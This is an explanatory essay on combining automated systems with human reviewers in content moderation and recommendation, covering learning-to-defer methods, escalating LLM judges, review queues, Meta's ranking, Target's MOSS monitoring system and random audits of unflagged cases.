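The left-hand side is the probability that the model's best guess is right. A neural network can learn this rule if it has one extra output, "defer", and is trained to choose that output on examples that the expert labelled correctly. The same network learns to classify, so it can concentrate on cases that the expert finds hard. Training requires examples with both the correct answer and the expert's answer, and the method assumes that the expert's accuracy won't change once the system is in use.

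In one test, the cases were small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the researchers simulated the expert, an average person, by drawing from real people's answers. The simulated expert was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for an older method that estimates the model's and the expert's confidence separately. However, the combined system sent 48% of the photographs to the expert, while the older method sent 21%, so it compares less favourably if human time is scarce.

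A platform can discourage unnecessary deferrals by adding a penalty to each deferral. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the total penalty at α + β if the expert is wrong and β if the expert is right, where β is the penalty for consulting the expert at all. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, deferring is worthwhile only when the expert is more than ten percentage points more likely to be right than the model. By that standard, the people in the fact-checking study were barely worth consulting, even on the sentences where they did better.

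Rules based on accuracy alone would also fail to send the possible scam to a reviewer. A model that calls it harmless is right 90% of the time, so review would add little accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can weight errors differently, and a platform could weight each error by severity times expected impressions. Their experiments mostly weight all errors equally.

Combining a model with a person can also make the result less fair than either alone. In another test, a classifier and a simulated expert had to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, and the expert's was 3 points higher. When the older method divided the tweets between them, the gap grew to 44.9 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly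 reduce it. A platform that defers cases should therefore measure errors by group for the whole system as well as its parts.

### Escalating from a cheap judge to a person

If a language model does the first review, it can pass on the cases it finds difficult. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, work out how to do this while keeping a promised level of agreement with people. Their judges compare two pieces of text and choose the better one:

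1. A small, cheap model judges the pair several times. Each time, its prompt includes examples of different people's choices, so it imitates several raters.
2. If the imitated raters mostly agree, the model's answer stands.
3. If they don't, the pair goes to a stronger model, which repeats the process.
4. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no answer.

The researchers set the thresholds using a calibration set of about 500 pairs that people have already judged. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step, each time calculating a pessimistic estimate of how often the model disagrees with people. Suppose 200 pairs pass a threshold and the model disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, but the pessimistic estimate is about 13%, so the researchers could promise 85% agreement at that threshold but not 90%.

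On conversations with chatbots, the strongest judge (GPT-4) agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the full system judged 63.2% of cases and reached the target in 91% of repeated trials. It used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the cases it judged.

Jung and colleagues' method leaves some cases unanswered, and a platform could pass these to people. If the method judged 50,000 recommendations and left 36.8% unanswered, reviewers would have 18,400 to judge, which would take about 102 hours at 20 seconds each. Those cases would also be harder than average. When the researchers collected several human judgments per case, an average of 81.5% of people agreed with the majority on the unanswered cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore weaker evidence on an unanswered case.

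The 85% agreement guarantee is an average over the cases the system answers, so all of the disagreements could still involve the most harmful items. It also requires the calibration set to resemble later cases, although the system still met its guarantees when tested on text from chatbots missing from that set. Agreement is measured against a panel's majority view, and a recommendation that most of a panel would like can still be wrong for the user who gets it.

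### Queues with limited capacity

None of these methods limits how many cases reach people on a busy day. Facebook users published about 60 billion posts a month in 2023, and the company had about 15,000 reviewers, according to figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is about four million posts per reviewer each month. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on controlling how cases are shared among experts, but when cases queue, waiting time is also a problem.

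Waiting times rise steeply when reviewers have almost no slack. In the simplest model of a queue, if reviewers are busy for a share *u* of their time, the average time from a case's arrival to its verdict is

$$\frac{\text{average review time}}{1-u}$$

Raising *u* from 96.4% to 99.6% makes this nine times as long. Makhijani and colleagues got a similar result from a detailed simulation of Facebook's system. Moving one queue of work to a different office raised that office's workload by the same amount and increased the average time to a verdict from 189 seconds to 1,343. A platform that fills every minute of its reviewers' day may therefore prevent less harm than one that leaves them some idle time.

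The order of review also affects how much harm posts do. Suppose two posts will each do 10,000 units of harm, one evenly over two hours and the other evenly over 100 hours, and each takes an hour to review. If the reviewer starts with the fast post, it does 5,000 units of harm before it is removed, and the slow one does 200. If the reviewer starts with the slow post, the fast one does the full 10,000. Meta therefore ranks posts by how quickly the value of reviewing them is changing, not by the total.

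Meta's risk scores come from many models, some for nudity, some for hate speech, and a score of 0.8 from one may indicate less risk than 0.6 from another. Avadhanula and colleagues rescale the scores using reviewers' verdicts, so that models with good recent records count for more. They treat the task as a bandit problem and add a bonus to models with few recent verdicts so that the system tries them out. The scaling updates every five minutes. This was useful after the final of the men's European football championship in 2021, when racist comments aimed at black players used emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Engineers could quickly add a simple detector for those emojis and let the system adjust its weight using reviewers' verdicts.

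In an August 2021 test of about two million reviews, the new ranking raised the total value of reviewed posts by 13% with the same number of reviewers. Meta estimated that the old ranking would have needed 780,000 more working hours a year to match it, or about 390 full-time reviewers. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 25.2%. The measure also uses Meta's own severity numbers, so the test showed that reviewers saw more of what Meta considers important.

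Lykouris and Weng add the length of the queue to the decision about whether a post should join it. Their rule admits a post if

$$\beta \times r \times \ell \;\ge\; Q$$

where *r* is the expected harm per period if no person reviews the post, *ℓ* is how long the post will stay in circulation, *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β sets the balance between them. The harm *r* assumes that the machine does the better of keeping and removing the post, as in the example of withheld videos. If β is 0.01, a post with an avoidable loss of 500 joins the queue when five similar posts are waiting, but not when six are. The standard for admission therefore rises automatically on busy days.

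In a simulation where the number of available reviewers rose and fell, this rule performed close to an idealised benchmark, while several rules that ignored the queue did much worse. The evidence comes entirely from theory and simulation, which assume that reviewers never make mistakes, that the platform knows how long each post will circulate, and that the harmfulness of each type of post doesn't change over time.

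Nearly all of this research concerns posts that break rules, and one verdict can remove such a post from everyone's feed. But if a comedy doesn't suit one user, a verdict corrects only that person's feed, so *n* may be 1. Paying someone to review such an error will rarely be worthwhile unless its cause affects many other recommendations.

### Target's monitoring system

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system at the American retailer Target that looks for such causes. MOSS has run for over six months and checks product recommendations every four hours:

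1. It picks a sample of products. Popular ones are more likely to be chosen, but a minimum weight ensures that rarely viewed products also appear.
2. It collects the recommendations that appear alongside each product.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads the product titles and a description of what the recommendations are for, such as substitutes or items people buy together. It scores each recommendation from 1 to 10.
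4. A score of 3 or less raises an alert, and a second prompt asks for the likely cause, such as a wrong category or bad data.
5. People review the alerts and look for patterns.

In one run, the alerts included nappies and oven cleaner recommended next to a flavoured beer. MOSS checks whether two products belong together and uses no data about individual shoppers, so it can't detect when a sensible recommendation doesn't suit the person who sees it.

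Before Target settled on its current prompt, experts reviewed 116 alerts. They considered 98 (84%) worth acting on, although only 65 (56%) met the strict definition of a bad recommendation. Nesen and colleagues explain that the strict definition left out borderline cases that still deserved a look. The alerts may also have influenced the experts, since a MOSS alert includes the judge's score and reasoning, while the people who applied the strict definition saw no scores.

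Reviewing alerts can't reveal what the judge missed. For that, Target had experts label 498 pairs of products whatever the judge thought of them. The main comparison used 421 of these, of which 77 were bad. The reported rates imply roughly these counts for the original prompt and the one Target now uses:

| | Original prompt | Current prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations flagged | 58 of 77 | 45 of 77 |
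| Good recommendations flagged | 43 | 40 |

The current prompt missed 32 of the 77 bad recommendations, a recall of 0.584. Target chose it partly to reduce alerts to a number its reviewers could handle, and partly because software could read the model's answers more easily. It improved precision for related items, the most common type of recommendation, but overall it removed 16 alerts, 13 of which were correct. If Target had only wanted fewer alerts, it might have done better to keep the original prompt and review a random sample of its alerts. A random 85 of the original 101 would have included about 49 bad recommendations, compared with the 45 that the current prompt caught.

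The system's main successes were finding two faults in the software behind the recommendations. One was an error in a statistical calculation that spoiled the recommendations for rarely viewed products in a few categories. If such products get 1% of traffic and their clicks fall by half, total clicks fall by only 0.5%, which is easy to miss. The alerts were concentrated in those categories, which led engineers to the faulty step. Without a minimum weight for rare products, the sample might have contained too few of them to show a pattern.

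The other fault was in how Target filled empty slots in its suggestions of items to buy together. A board book for small children appeared with an adult horror paperback and an adult romance. Engineers compared the live system with a new version on the same 99 products and found that 41.6% of the live system's recommendations raised an alert, compared with 9.8% of the new version's.

That is a large drop, but the same judge scored both versions, and no person or customer confirmed its size. The new version also made far fewer recommendations, 348 instead of 995, and the number that raised no alert fell from about 581 to 314. Some of the improvement came from recommending less, though leaving a space empty may well be better than filling it with a bad recommendation. The judge wrongly flagged 11.7% of the good recommendations in the labelled pairs, which is more than the 9.8% of all recommendations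 it flagged here. Its error rates must have been different for these products, so the true share of bad recommendations could be higher or lower than 9.8%.

### What triage misses

If reviewers see only the outputs a model is unsure about, they will miss the mistakes it makes confidently. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI checker made about 236 mistakes. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among sentences the checker was confident about and would never have reached a reviewer.

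The danger is greater if the recommender's own scores determine which recommendations people review. *Fine-grained large-scale content recommendations for MSX sellers* (Singh, Pasricha and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender at Microsoft that picks five documents out of about 40,000 to help a salesperson with a possible deal. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with the average ratings of three experts on 22 test queries, and the researchers suggest using the scores to sort good recommendations from bad ones for expert review. This would help find deals for which the catalogue has no suitable document. But a document that the recommender badly overrates gets a high score by definition, so it would look like one of the safest recommendations.

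A separate judge can have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended not to give very low scores, even when its written comments described a poor match. If a system raises an alert only for low scores, it will miss many bad recommendations when the judge scores this way.

Missing labels can make these blind spots permanent. Reviewers' verdicts train the models that choose the next cases, so if nobody reviews a type of item, the model's errors about it go uncorrected. Lykouris and Weng simulated a system with two types of post, one of which was harmful 95% of the time. Although the system allowed for its uncertainty about unfamiliar posts when choosing what to review, the other type always had the longer queue and filled every review slot. Reviewers therefore never saw a post of the mostly harmful type, and the system never learned that it was harmful.

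Too many alerts are also a problem, because reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong start to skim. When errors are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If one recommendation in 1,000 is seriously bad, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one alert in 12 will be real. In one typical run, MOSS scored 1,773 pairs and raised alerts on 28.4% of them (about 500). Six such runs a day would produce about 3,000 alerts, though many would probably be repeats. Grouping alerts by likely cause helps, because a reviewer can check a handful from each group before deciding whether the rest need attention.

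Reviewers may also defer to the model. Jain and colleagues gave people different kinds of help with sentences that an AI checker was unsure about. Showing them the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found raised the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%. For recommendations, this suggests showing a reviewer the user's history and the item but not the model's score. However, as people got better at the task, even the search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and some of the kinds of help that steered them more towards an answer made it worse.

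Finally, reviewers who see cases one at a time cannot detect harm that comes from a series of individually acceptable items, however well the platform ranks the cases.

### Checking some unflagged cases at random

The main remedy is to set aside some reviews for a random sample of the recommendations that the system did not flag. Suppose a platform shows a million recommendations a day and flags 10,000 of them, half of which are actually bad. Its reviewers can check 1,000 a day. If they check only flagged recommendations, they find about 500 errors a day and the system seems to work well.

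Suppose they move 100 of those daily reviews to random unflagged cases. After 30 days they have checked 3,000 and found 60 bad ones, a rate of 2%, plus or minus half a percentage point. That implies about 19,800 unflagged errors a day, compared with 5,000 flagged ones. The system flags only about a fifth of the errors, which the platform could not have learned from the flagged cases alone.

Reviewers find fewer errors when some of their checks are random. A random check finds an error 2% of the time and a check of a flagged case 50% of the time, so replacing 100 flagged cases a day with random checks means finding about 48 fewer errors. If the platform has ranked its queue by expected loss, the missed errors can be much less harmful than average, because the random checks replace the 100 least important cases.

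Random checks also test the probabilities that the ranking depends on. If the model gives each of 500 randomly chosen items a 10% chance of being a scam, reviewers should find about 50 scams among them. If they find only 10, the platform has been sending too many possible scams to its reviewers ahead of clickbait.

Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside a fixed number of reviewers for labelling wastes their time when the main queue is long. They instead move a post to the front of the queue when it is still uncertain whether posts of its type are harmful on average, with no more than one such post waiting at a time. In their simulation, this got reviews for the type of post that had otherwise gone unreviewed. The method takes little reviewer time and fills gaps that the system can detect, but it stops collecting labels once the system is confident, and that confidence may be misplaced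 or out of date. Meta's bonus for unfamiliar risk models has a similar limit, since it only changes the order of posts that at least one model has flagged. A platform can vary the number of random checks with the length of the queue, but it should not let the number fall to zero.

The random cases should go into the same queue as the others, unmarked. Reviewers who know a case came from an alert may expect to find something wrong with it, and those who know it was picked at random may barely examine it. The platform can also show some cases to two reviewers, only one of whom sees the machine's score, to measure how much the score changes their verdicts.

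Random checks are much less useful for rare, severe errors, because 3,000 cases are unlikely to include any. The platform can improve its chances with stratified sampling, drawing more checks from items with large audiences or the feeds of vulnerable users. It can also follow up complaints and look for other items with the same fault. But reviewers with a budget of this size will probably miss a dangerous item if few people see it and it resembles nothing that anyone has flagged or reported.
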